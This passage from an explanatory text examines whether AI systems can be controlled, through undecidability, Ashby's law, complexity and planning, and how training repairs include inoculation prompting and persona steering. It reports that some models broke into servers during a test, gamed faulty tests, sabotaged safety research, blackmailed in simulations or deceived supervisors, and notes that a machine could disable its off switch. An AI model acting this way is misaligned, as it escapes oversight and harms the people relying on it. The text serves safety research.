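3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the system, at least as far as decisions can show.
4. This contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

Yampolskiy's argument rules out predicting every decision, but it leaves open how many decisions people can predict. A passenger who drives badly can still predict that an expert driver will stop at a red light. The argument also assumes that the person has no help. Someone with an exact copy of the system could give it the same input and random numbers and see the decision in advance, although this would be of little use if the input were unknown until the last moment. This is consistent with the argument, because the person and the copy together would be as capable as the system. The argument therefore limits what unaided people can predict, but does not show that the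 behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Whether a general procedure could check every possible program is a separate question, about undecidability.

A common reply is that outcomes may be predictable where moves are not. Chess players have ratings, and the usual formula for the expected score of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference between the ratings. With a difference of 800 points, the stronger player can expect 99 per cent of the points. The weaker player cannot foresee the winning moves, or they would play better, but they can be almost certain of the result. Greater ability makes the result more predictable.

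The reply works for chess because everyone knows what a chess program is trying to achieve and the rules limit how it can do so. Neither condition is guaranteed for a system that has learned its behaviour. Training data may fit several goals equally well, so the system's developers may not know which outcome to expect. Even if they do, the way the system reaches that outcome may be harmful. People could safely predict that OpenAI's models would look for ways to do well on their test in July 2026, but they could not predict from that alone that the models would break into Hugging Face's servers. Predicting the outcome would have been enough if the test environment, like the rules of chess, had allowed only actions that its designers could accept.

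## Whether such systems can be controlled in principle

If an environment allows only acceptable actions, its designers do not have to know which of them a system will choose. Control means keeping something within chosen limits, and even simple devices can do this without a forecast. Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and a thermostat turns on a 2,000-watt heater whenever the temperature drops below 20°C. The heater can keep the room up to 20 degrees warmer than the outside air, so the thermostat works in any weather above freezing. The installer needs to know how cold the winters get but does not have to predict each day's weather.

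W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described an extreme case in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Someone sitting behind drawn blinds in a room with a very good air-conditioner cannot tell whether it is hot outside, because the better the room's temperature is controlled, the less a person can learn from it about the weather.

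### Control without prediction, understanding or alignment

Control differs from prediction, understanding and alignment. Prediction means knowing in advance what a system will do, understanding means knowing how it produces its behaviour, and alignment means that its goals match what people want. Astronomers can predict and understand eclipses but cannot prevent them. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon, even when their aims match. But a zoo can control a tiger as long as the cage holds, even if its keepers cannot predict or explain the tiger's moods and do not share its aims.

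Each of the three can still make control easier. Prediction helps designers decide which limits they need, and a system with good aims will reach those limits less often.

Unpredictable behaviour makes it impossible to verify that a system is safe only when the range of its possible actions is also unknown. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) quotes a broader view that ties control to prediction. It holds that nobody can verify that a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. But nobody knows how a die will land either, and anyone who looks at its six faces can verify that it will never show a seven.

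### What it means to lose control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger tells it to stop:

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet |
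| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger needs exercise |

The passenger decides less in each row than in the one above, and in the last row the car is in charge. Yampolskiy argues that no type guarantees both safety and control. Literal obedience can be dangerous, delegation leaves the passenger without control, and the types in between trade some of one for more of the other. He also offers a short proof against explicit control. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it complies or not.

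No person could obey that order either. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, describes the proof as one about degenerate conditions that involve self-reference. The proof shows that no system can obey every possible order. The paradox does not affect control in the sense of keeping a system within its limits, since a car that ignores the order can still keep to the speed limit and have working brakes.

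Yampolskiy's conclusion is also narrower than his title. He studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But even if nobody can control the hardest system, people may still be able to control simpler ones, and Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about "loss of control" often do not define control. Most use the phrase to mean that humans can no longer oversee or constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues start from what people want to achieve, and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not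 control the draw, because the win was luck.

On this account, control requires the ability to set goals and change them later. It also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbs the plan, and parts whose goals fit together.

By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may become unable to reach reliable verdicts, even if every program involved did what its user asked. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. Any claim about control therefore has to specify who has it and over what. For example, a firm may fully control its pricing software while the authorities are losing the ability to keep the market competitive.

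The wider definition is useful for questions about society, but most arguments that control is impossible are about whether anyone can keep a particular kind of machine within limits.

### No program can check every program

One such argument comes from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program can answer it correctly in finite time for every possible case. In 1936 Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program T and input I, whether T will eventually stop when it runs on I. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

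Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything one might ask about a program's behaviour:

*If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.*

"What a program computes" means which output, if any, it gives for each input. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 1,000 instructions, which anyone can answer by counting them.

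The proof shows that a checker for any such property could be turned into a checker for halting. Call the property P, and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If it has P, the same proof works for the property "not P".) Since some programs have P, pick one and call it G. To find out whether T halts on I, write a new program M that does the following with any input x:

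1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Run G on x and give G's output.

If T halts on I, then M gives the same outputs as G, so it has P. If T never halts on I, M never gets past its first step, so it gives no output for any x and lacks P. A program that could decide whether M has P would therefore also decide whether T halts on I, and Turing proved that no program can do that in every case.

#### From halting to harm

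Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They imagine a checker that decides, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. They then describe a program that runs any given program T on an input I in isolation and afterwards harms humans. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the checker could not exist without solving the halting problem, which no program can do.

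"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The paper assumes that the machine can run any program that any computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can harm people. Since no program can predict harm in every such case, the paper concludes that containment is impossible.

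This definition of containment is stricter than safety requires, because the strategy must also let every harmless program run. A controller that blocked every program it could not prove harmless would stop many useful programs, but it would let no harmful one through. A controller could also wait instead of deciding in advance. It could let the program in the proof run T on I for as long as that takes and intervene only if the program reaches the harmful operation. That operation is easy to recognise in the proof because it is a separate, explicit instruction. Recognising harm is much harder in practice, because the same instruction to send an email may be harmless or disastrous.

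A common and largely correct objection is that the theorem concerns all programs, not the particular one someone wants to use. Every checker fails on some program, but it does not follow that there is one program on which every checker fails. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs always stop. Alfonseca and colleagues partly avoid the objection by assuming a single machine that can run any program. The program is then part of the machine's input, so the problem is again undecidable.

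That assumption, however, requires unlimited memory. A computer with M bits of memory can be in only 2^M different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Whether a real computer will halt is therefore decidable. For a memory of a million bits, though, the number of states has about 300,000 digits, so running the computer for that many steps is impossible in practice.

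For real machines, the result is thus about how much computation checking requires. A checker that always finishes within n steps can still fail on a program that has time to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that each computer would need a much bigger one to check it, which would itself need a still bigger one.

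#### Systems designed for proof

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every AI system for alignment, but conclude that developers should build systems that are easier to check. If engineers start with parts that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, the resulting system has that property too. They can build an endless variety of systems this way without a method that works on every other system.

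An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always stops. Its inputs also have a fixed size. For example, a network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels can receive 2^784 (about 10^236) different images. Someone could in principle check the output for each one, but in practice they would need a shortcut, such as working out the regions of input within which the network behaves in a simple way.

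Designers can sometimes guarantee that a system's output stays within limits without checking the network. Suppose a network is meant to report the probability that a picture shows a cat, but sometimes outputs 1.3 or −0.2. A final step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees a number between 0 and 1, whatever the network has learned, though that number may still be wrong.

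Melo and colleagues extend this idea to a filter. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard answer. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, provided that both programs always stop. This does not prove that the judge's decisions are correct, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

The guarantee can also fail when software runs the model in a loop, as in an agent. Each pass may end even if the loop never does, and a judge that checks one output at a time may approve a series of steps that are harmful together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps.

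However, they also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, which is too strong. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and does something harmful only if T has halted by then. The program stops for every n, but deciding whether any n leads to harm requires deciding whether T ever halts on I, which is the halting problem. To make harm decidable, designers have to limit the inputs as well as the running time.

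Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the general reply. They point out that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, works only for restricted kinds of program and input. They argue that a superintelligence could not help with epidemics, poverty and climate change under such restrictions. That may be true, but this claim about usefulness does not follow from the theorem. They also overlook the option of restricting only what the machine can do to the world. In runtime assurance, a verified gate limits the actions of a system whose internal workings nobody has verified.

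### Twelve disturbances, three responses

A controller also needs enough different responses. Suppose something knocks a dial forward from 0 by 1 to 12 steps. The controller sees the knock and can turn the dial back by 0, 4 or 8 steps. After a knock of 7, turning it back by 4 leaves it at position 3. The controller can ensure that the dial always ends up at 1, 2, 3 or 4, but no strategy can reduce the number of possible final positions below four.

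Ashby proved the general rule, known as the law of requisite variety. If D is the number of possible disturbances and R the number of responses, then

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

which here is 12/3 = 4. With V for the logarithm of each number, the rule becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The rule assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. With three responses, at most three disturbances can lead to the same outcome, so twelve disturbances must lead to at least four different outcomes. This follows from counting alone, so no invention can get around it while the assumption holds.

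The argument that AI cannot be controlled is that a general system in a complicated world can produce far more situations than its overseers have responses, so they cannot limit the results to the few they want. Yampolskiy adds that a controller needs a model of whatever it controls, and that people cannot model a superintelligence. He relies on a later theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant, which, as he quotes it, covers regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". Less successful regulators can still be good enough. A thermostat has no model of the weather and always lets the temperature drift slightly before it reacts, but it keeps the room comfortable.

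#### When the condition fails

The condition often does not hold. Suppose the dial has notches at the even numbers only, so that after a knock of 7 it rolls on to 8. Two different knocks now lead to each resting place, and the controller's three responses can bring the dial to either 2 or 4 every time. If at most k disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, Ashby's rule becomes

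number of different outcomes ≥ D / (k · R)

With k = 2, this gives 12/6 = 2.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that people often quote the law without this correction, as if a controller always needed at least as many responses as there are disturbances, which is false in general. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons has only two responses, moving about randomly more often or less often. It still copes with a complicated environment, because random movement is usually enough to take it somewhere better.

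An off switch is the most important exception for machines. If it works, it stops the machine whatever the machine was doing, so a single response can cover every disturbance. Using it means losing whatever the machine was useful for, and it does not undo damage that has already happened. It also fails if the machine can disable it or has copied itself elsewhere.

#### Three ways to need fewer responses

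Even where the condition holds, the law limits the number of different outcomes, not the number of bad ones. If all four final positions of the dial are acceptable, the controller needs no more control. Ashby mentions the possibility of accepting more outcomes but calls it somewhat trivial. It is less trivial for a chatbot, which doesn't need to give one particular answer to each question. Ruling out a few kinds of harmful answer still leaves it millions of others.

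People can also strengthen the controller by using software to monitor more situations than they could watch themselves. They need to control that software too, but it may be much simpler than the system it monitors.

Ashby was most interested in the possibility that the disturbances are less varied than they look. Ten two-position switches seem to present the controller with 1,024 combinations, but if the first switch always moves the other nine, only two can occur. He wrote that when the controller's capacity is fixed and nothing else can be done, finding such a constraint is its "only hope". Designers of AI systems can also create constraints. If a program summarises documents but cannot open a network connection, its overseers have far fewer possible actions to control than if it could use the whole internet.

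Ashby's law of requisite variety rules out control when the disturbances are varied, the acceptable outcomes are few, and the controller has too few responses. Whether this describes a particular AI system depends on what the system can do and what its users will tolerate. Nobody can reliably count a general-purpose agent's possible actions or the outcomes its users would accept, so the law is harder to apply to such an agent than to a simple device like a dial.

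### Ecosystems, markets and neural networks

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that deep networks, like ecosystems, markets and cultures, are complex adaptive systems, whose many interacting parts adapt to one another and to their surroundings. Attempts to control such systems directly often have the opposite effect. For example, new roads built to relieve congestion can attract so many drivers that traffic gets worse, and a predator brought into a park to get rid of an invasive species can eat the native ones as well.

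Steinhardt attributes these failures to feedback and emergence. The parts react to an intervention, so the system may counteract it or respond out of proportion. Inspecting the parts one by one does not reveal what will go wrong, because the behaviour arises from their interactions. He concludes that the usual engineering methods, such as dividing a machine into independent modules and adding spare parts, will not be enough to make deep networks safe.

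He did not conclude that control is impossible. He recommended, for example, using a variety of models so that they do not all fail in the same way, training models to pursue limited aims, and not building some systems at all. He also advised against starting with weak human supervision and improving it gradually, since a model might learn to deceive the weak supervisors and then get better at deception as they improved.

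An obvious objection is that a network's weights have no goals. Traffic gets worse because drivers have their own reasons to use the new road, whereas a weight changes only when training changes it. Steinhardt replied that groups of units inside a network might come to act like separate agents, as compulsions seem to do in the human brain. He also pointed out that a network in use interacts with people, companies and other programs, which adapt. The point about groups of units was a conjecture, and he acknowledged that resistance to change and goals of this kind were not yet common in deep networks. His point about users is better supported, since people who want a chatbot to break its rules change their requests when its developers block the old ones.

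Engineers also have access to networks that no one has to an economy. In *AI is easy to control*, an essay published later in 2023, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope stressed that developers can see and change every weight in a network, while almost nothing similar is possible with a human brain. Developers can also copy a network, run the same test on it a thousand times and go back to an earlier version, whereas a central bank cannot first try an interest rate on a copy of the country. But the weights are hard to understand even when developers can read them, and going back to an earlier version works only while developers know where all the copies are.

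Others thought Steinhardt too optimistic. One critic replied that high-quality supervision will not exist once a model is far more capable than its supervisors, so starting with it would only postpone the problem. This would undermine one of his remedies, but only if the gap in capability grows that wide and machines cannot help with the supervision.

The examples of failure are selective, too. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, although viruses, hosts and societies form a complex adaptive system, and fishing quotas have helped some fish populations to recover. A list of interventions that backfired shows that interventions can backfire, but not how often. Estimating that would require a list of interventions drawn up before anyone knew the results.

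#### Does general intelligence rule out control?

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reaches a stronger conclusion from similar premises. He argues that an agent with general intelligence cannot be under near-total human control "even in principle". The argument has four main steps:

1. To be useful in an unpredictable world, an agent needs autonomy, creativity, motives of its own and lifelong learning.
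2. Nobody can anticipate every situation that such an agent will meet, or what it will do there.
3. The same abilities allow it to deceive, disobey and do harm, and continued learning may erase the good behaviour it started with.
4. Powerful general agents and near-total control are therefore incompatible.

The claim about usefulness is doubtful because many useful machines have few of these abilities, though Minai says that even a robot waiter would need all of them. A developer can also freeze an agent's weights between updates, which limits what it learns from use.

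Some situations will almost certainly come as a surprise, but the die and the thermostat show that this alone does not prevent control. Minai must also claim that any limit on the agent's actions would either fail in an unforeseen situation or make the agent useless. He partly builds this into his definitions. He describes an autonomous agent as, "by definition", beyond total human monitoring and control, and general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on the agent's own behalf. Under these definitions his conclusion follows, but developers can then ask whether they need to build such an agent.

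Minai thinks that in practice developers can at best achieve "bounded alignment", where an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with a well-behaved person or a trained animal. This is less reassuring when a system has a huge number of users, because even rare failures add up.

Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control any complex system. According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb such a system but never command it, and recommend working with its own logic, for instance by shaping the conditions in which it operates. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A government that uses taxes to cut pollution can reliably get cleaner air without commanding each factory. The disagreement is then mostly about whether indirect influence counts as control.

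### Planning for consequences nobody anticipated

Even people who command a system completely may not foresee what it will lead to. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons for this in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*:

- *Ignorance.* People act without knowing enough, sometimes because finding out would take too long.
- *Error.* They may assume, for example, that what worked before will work again in new conditions.
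- *Immediate interest.* They want one result so much that they do not consider the others.
- *Basic values.* They feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. In Max Weber's account, which Merton used, religious people who worked hard and spent little grew rich, and their wealth weakened their religion.
- *Predictions that change behaviour.* A public forecast can prevent its own fulfilment. Merton suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent it.

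Several of the causes on Merton's list have counterparts in AI development. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, it put immediate interest ahead of warning signs. The list explains why such mistakes recur, but it does not show that they are inevitable. More research can reduce ignorance and error. Merton also emphasised that unanticipated consequences need not be undesirable.

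David Collingridge described a further difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, an early British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. When the larger effects became obvious, people had already built suburbs and industries around the car.

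This is a dilemma only if knowledge always arrives after a technology has become hard to change, and Collingridge did not think that was inevitable. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply, actively looking for mistakes, and not depending on a single option. Developers who follow this advice would release a system to a few users, watch what happens, and keep the old version ready. Even a very widely used product can be easy to change in some respects, as OpenAI showed when it returned to the earlier GPT-4o.

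Staged release works only if the harm appears before the next stage. If a harm becomes visible three months after someone starts using a system, and the number of users doubles every month, the system will have 8,000 users by the time the first 1,000 show the harm. A slower release would help, but competing companies have reasons to hurry.

Some effects do not appear on a small scale. In German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose only when both stations had adopted pricing software, so a trial at one station would not have revealed the increase. Other decisions cannot be introduced in stages because nobody can reverse them. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better model, but it cannot recall the copies.

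### What follows from the four arguments

The arguments differ in whether they prove that something is impossible or give reasons to expect trouble:

| Argument | What it establishes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No general guarantee: no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless | Proofs about chosen designs, and checks that reject whatever they cannot prove harmless |
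| Requisite variety | No guarantee for some designs, when the controller has too few responses for the disturbances | Wider tolerances, fewer possible actions, a working off switch |
| Complexity | Difficulty: interventions often have unintended effects | Indirect control, and tests on copies |
| Planning | Difficulty: the effects may become clear only when change is expensive | Reversible decisions in stages, if the harm appears early enough |

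These arguments concern different things, so together they do not prove that control is impossible. For example, a system simple enough to verify could still have social effects that nobody anticipated, and one too complicated to verify could be harmless because it can only choose which of two songs to play.

Yampolskiy would answer that incomplete control is not enough, since for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". None of the four arguments supports that premise. People accept a small risk of failure in aircraft and dams because a single failure, however terrible, does limited damage. His premise would be reasonable for a machine that could cause a global catastrophe the first time it exceeded its limits. People still decide whether to build such a machine and how much to connect it to.

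## Repairing behaviour through training

OpenAI could make several attempts to stop ChatGPT mentioning goblins, because each failure did little harm. To repair learned behaviour, developers look for its cause, then change the training data, the prompts that accompany the data, or the network's activations during training. They usually test the repaired model only for the symptom that worried them, so a fault can survive in a form the tests do not cover.

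### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

The easiest way to look for a cause is to compare outputs with and without the behaviour, as OpenAI did to find the goblin reward. This works well when a program can detect the behaviour and there are only a few possible causes. It is less useful when the possible causes are thousands of training examples.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Leaving out one example and retraining would measure this directly, but it takes a complete training run for every example. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, replace the retraining with a calculation. Let g list how steeply the loss on one example changes with each weight, let b list how steeply the behaviour changes with each weight, and let H describe the curvature of the average loss over all n examples. Leaving out the example then changes the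 behaviour by about

(1/n) · b · H⁻¹ · g

Suppose a model has a single weight and learns the average of 100 numbers by squared error. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 110. The slope of the loss on that number is 10 − 110 = −100, and H and b are both 1, so the formula predicts that leaving the number out would lower the model's output by 1, to 9. The actual average of the other 99 numbers is 8.99.

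In a large network H has a row and a column for every weight. With 7 billion weights that makes 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations, which are still slow. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time spent approximating H⁻¹. At that rate a million examples would take 13 days. A much simpler filter, which only measures how far each example's activations point in the direction of a trait, took 57 seconds.

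Influence functions also tend to pick out examples that only resemble the query on the surface. Kowal and colleagues traced a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The top results concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers used a direction for "evil" in the model's activations as the query instead of that answer, the top results concerned conspiracy theories, crime and slavery. This version took about as long to run.

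The best test of an attribution method is to remove the examples it identifies as causing a behaviour and train again. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice, training 12 models for each comparison. A model trained on all the examples gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

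The scores are therefore informative, but a drop of five points does not repair the behaviour. All the examples were harmful, and as few as 5 per cent of them, chosen at random, produced about as much misalignment as the whole set. The scores also worked best for the model that had computed them, so a developer cannot simply reuse a list of bad examples from someone else's model.

### Removing and adding data

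Filtering works better when most of the data are sound. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for "evil" answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. A model trained on only the 5 per cent of conversations that the simple filter rated safest also scored 67 for following instructions, but its evil score was 0.8.

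That is a large proportional improvement on a small problem, and the filter is not always so reliable. In another experiment, the bad half of the data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics, which can also make a model misaligned. Such mistakes don't look malicious, and the filter sometimes failed completely to find them. The slower influence methods did better. A filter that judges examples one at a time can't be expected to catch data like the innocent facts about Hitler.

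Developers can also add good examples to the bad ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A useful defence has to prevent broad misalignment without stopping the customer from teaching the model a task. The best overall was to mix in ordinary instruction-following examples, selected by how differently two models rate them:

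gap = log P(answer | aligned model) − log P(answer | misaligned model)

An aligned model would readily write the examples with a large gap and a misaligned one would not, so these examples should counteract the unwanted change most strongly. Paulo and colleagues report that none of the five defences prevented emergent misalignment without impairing the model's learning of the narrow task.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

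Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the training data and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example, in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when later tested without the instruction, but still often used capitals.

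#### Why it might work

Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the examples. An instruction that makes the bad behaviour likely leaves less to change. Suppose z is the model's general tendency to give malicious answers and a prompt requesting malice adds c to it, so that the probability of a malicious answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z + c)))

Before training, z is −5, and the model gives malicious answers to ordinary requests 0.7 per cent of the time. Training on malicious examples raises z until those examples have a probability of, say, 99 per cent, which requires z + c = 4.6, where c is the inoculation prompt's contribution. Without the prompt, z has to reach 4.6, and the model becomes malicious everywhere. If the prompt contributes 8, z only has to rise to −3.4, and the model gives malicious answers about 3 per cent of the time once the developers remove the prompt.

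This also explains why the wording matters. Tan and colleagues found that prompts worked against emergent misalignment only if they described the unwanted behaviour. An almost identical instruction that did not mention errors in the code did not work. They also taught a model that somebody called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish.

A prompt can also be too strong. If the data show a trait in 60 per cent of answers but the prompt alone produces it in 95 per cent, training will reduce the model's general tendency to show the trait. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a case of such "overinoculation" in a small experiment on traits such as playfulness and brevity. It also reports that the method could teach a model playfulness but almost no brevity from data that showed both traits.

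#### Results with harmful data

Tan and colleagues tried a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and a list of unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models did about as well as uninoculated ones on general instruction-following tests. They still learned the narrow behaviour, so inoculation would not help a developer who wants to get rid of the insecure code itself.

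The method can also interfere with behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it use capitals less, for unclear reasons, although this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model produces its own training examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with loopholes in the scoring. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models in MacDiarmid's study during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. They also report that Anthropic has begun to use the technique on Claude.

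*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently confirmed the main result. The study gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to frame a colleague or use blackmail in simulated offices. But models that learned to cheat under a prompt calling it "aligned behavior" scored about the same in these simulations as models that never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and others, found no measurable benefit on the models it used, so the technique does not work everywhere.

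Since the prompt has to be present throughout training, Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents (0.37 to 0.55 on their combined measure, against 0.25 to 0.36). What the model said about reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how practising it would change the model.

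#### The behaviour remains available

In the calculation above, the model still gives malicious answers 99 per cent of the time when the prompt is present. Inoculation changes what the model does by default but does not remove the behaviour. A company might accept this if only its own staff could supply the prompt, but other wordings can also trigger the malicious answers.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In a second experiment, they trained models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, these inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while uninoculated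 models did so 31 per cent of the time. With the training instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so they had apparently linked the behaviour to a few of the instruction's words rather than to its meaning.

A different inoculation prompt for the same data caused much less trouble, because only very similar prompts brought the persona back. Training that resembles Anthropic's also helped. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, the original prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the wrong answers. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included the writer's reasoning reduced the figure from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent, possibly because the reasoning states an innocent purpose for each wrong answer.

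### Steering the activations while the model learns

Instructions are a clumsy way to change a model's state, and some traits are hard to describe. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and four colleagues worked directly on the activations. Their procedure starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery. The model answers the same questions under two sets of prompts, one with instructions to show the trait and the other with instructions not to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the persona vector v is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, calculated like Soligo's direction for misalignment.

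The vector can flag data before any training takes place. For a request x with a proposed training answer y, let the current model write its own answer y′, and compare the activations a that the two produce:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a flattering example teaches little to a model that would have flattered anyway. The subtraction slows the check, which took Kowal and colleagues 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, but it is still about eight times faster than an influence function.

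#### Supplying the trait

Developers can subtract the vector while a finished model is answering, but strong steering can make its answers worse. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This works like the inoculation prompt, because the vector already supplies the trait and training is therefore less likely to build the trait into the weights.

Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves a model's general abilities. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changes. They fine-tuned three models on flattering answers and, separately, on answers with invented facts. Without steering, the models then scored 89 to 100 per cent for the trait they had been trained on. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering. It also gives the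 share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the models trained on invented facts carried out.

| Model | Flattery with steering | Invention with steering | Harmful requests carried out, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly prevented the trait. When the trait was inventing facts, steering increased the models' refusals of harmful requests far more than it reduced the invention. Refusals may have risen because steering undid damage that the fine-tuning data had caused. But steering Llama against flattery raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. General knowledge and coherence stayed almost the same, so a developer who measured only those would have missed these changes. Each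 result comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be due to chance.

The method also needs a vector for the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure cannot extract one for some traits, although researchers can sometimes take one from a related fine-tuned model.

#### Taking the concept away

Concept ablation works in the opposite way. Researchers find directions for unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations during fine-tuning, so training cannot use them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without this removal. In the earlier example of a model that learned to write bad code, the model's tendency to do harm was 3s + c for code and 3s + m for medicine, where s was the weight on a shared feature. Removing the shared feature during training leaves c for code and m for medicine. Training then raises c to 1 but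 does not change m, so the medical answers stay harmless.

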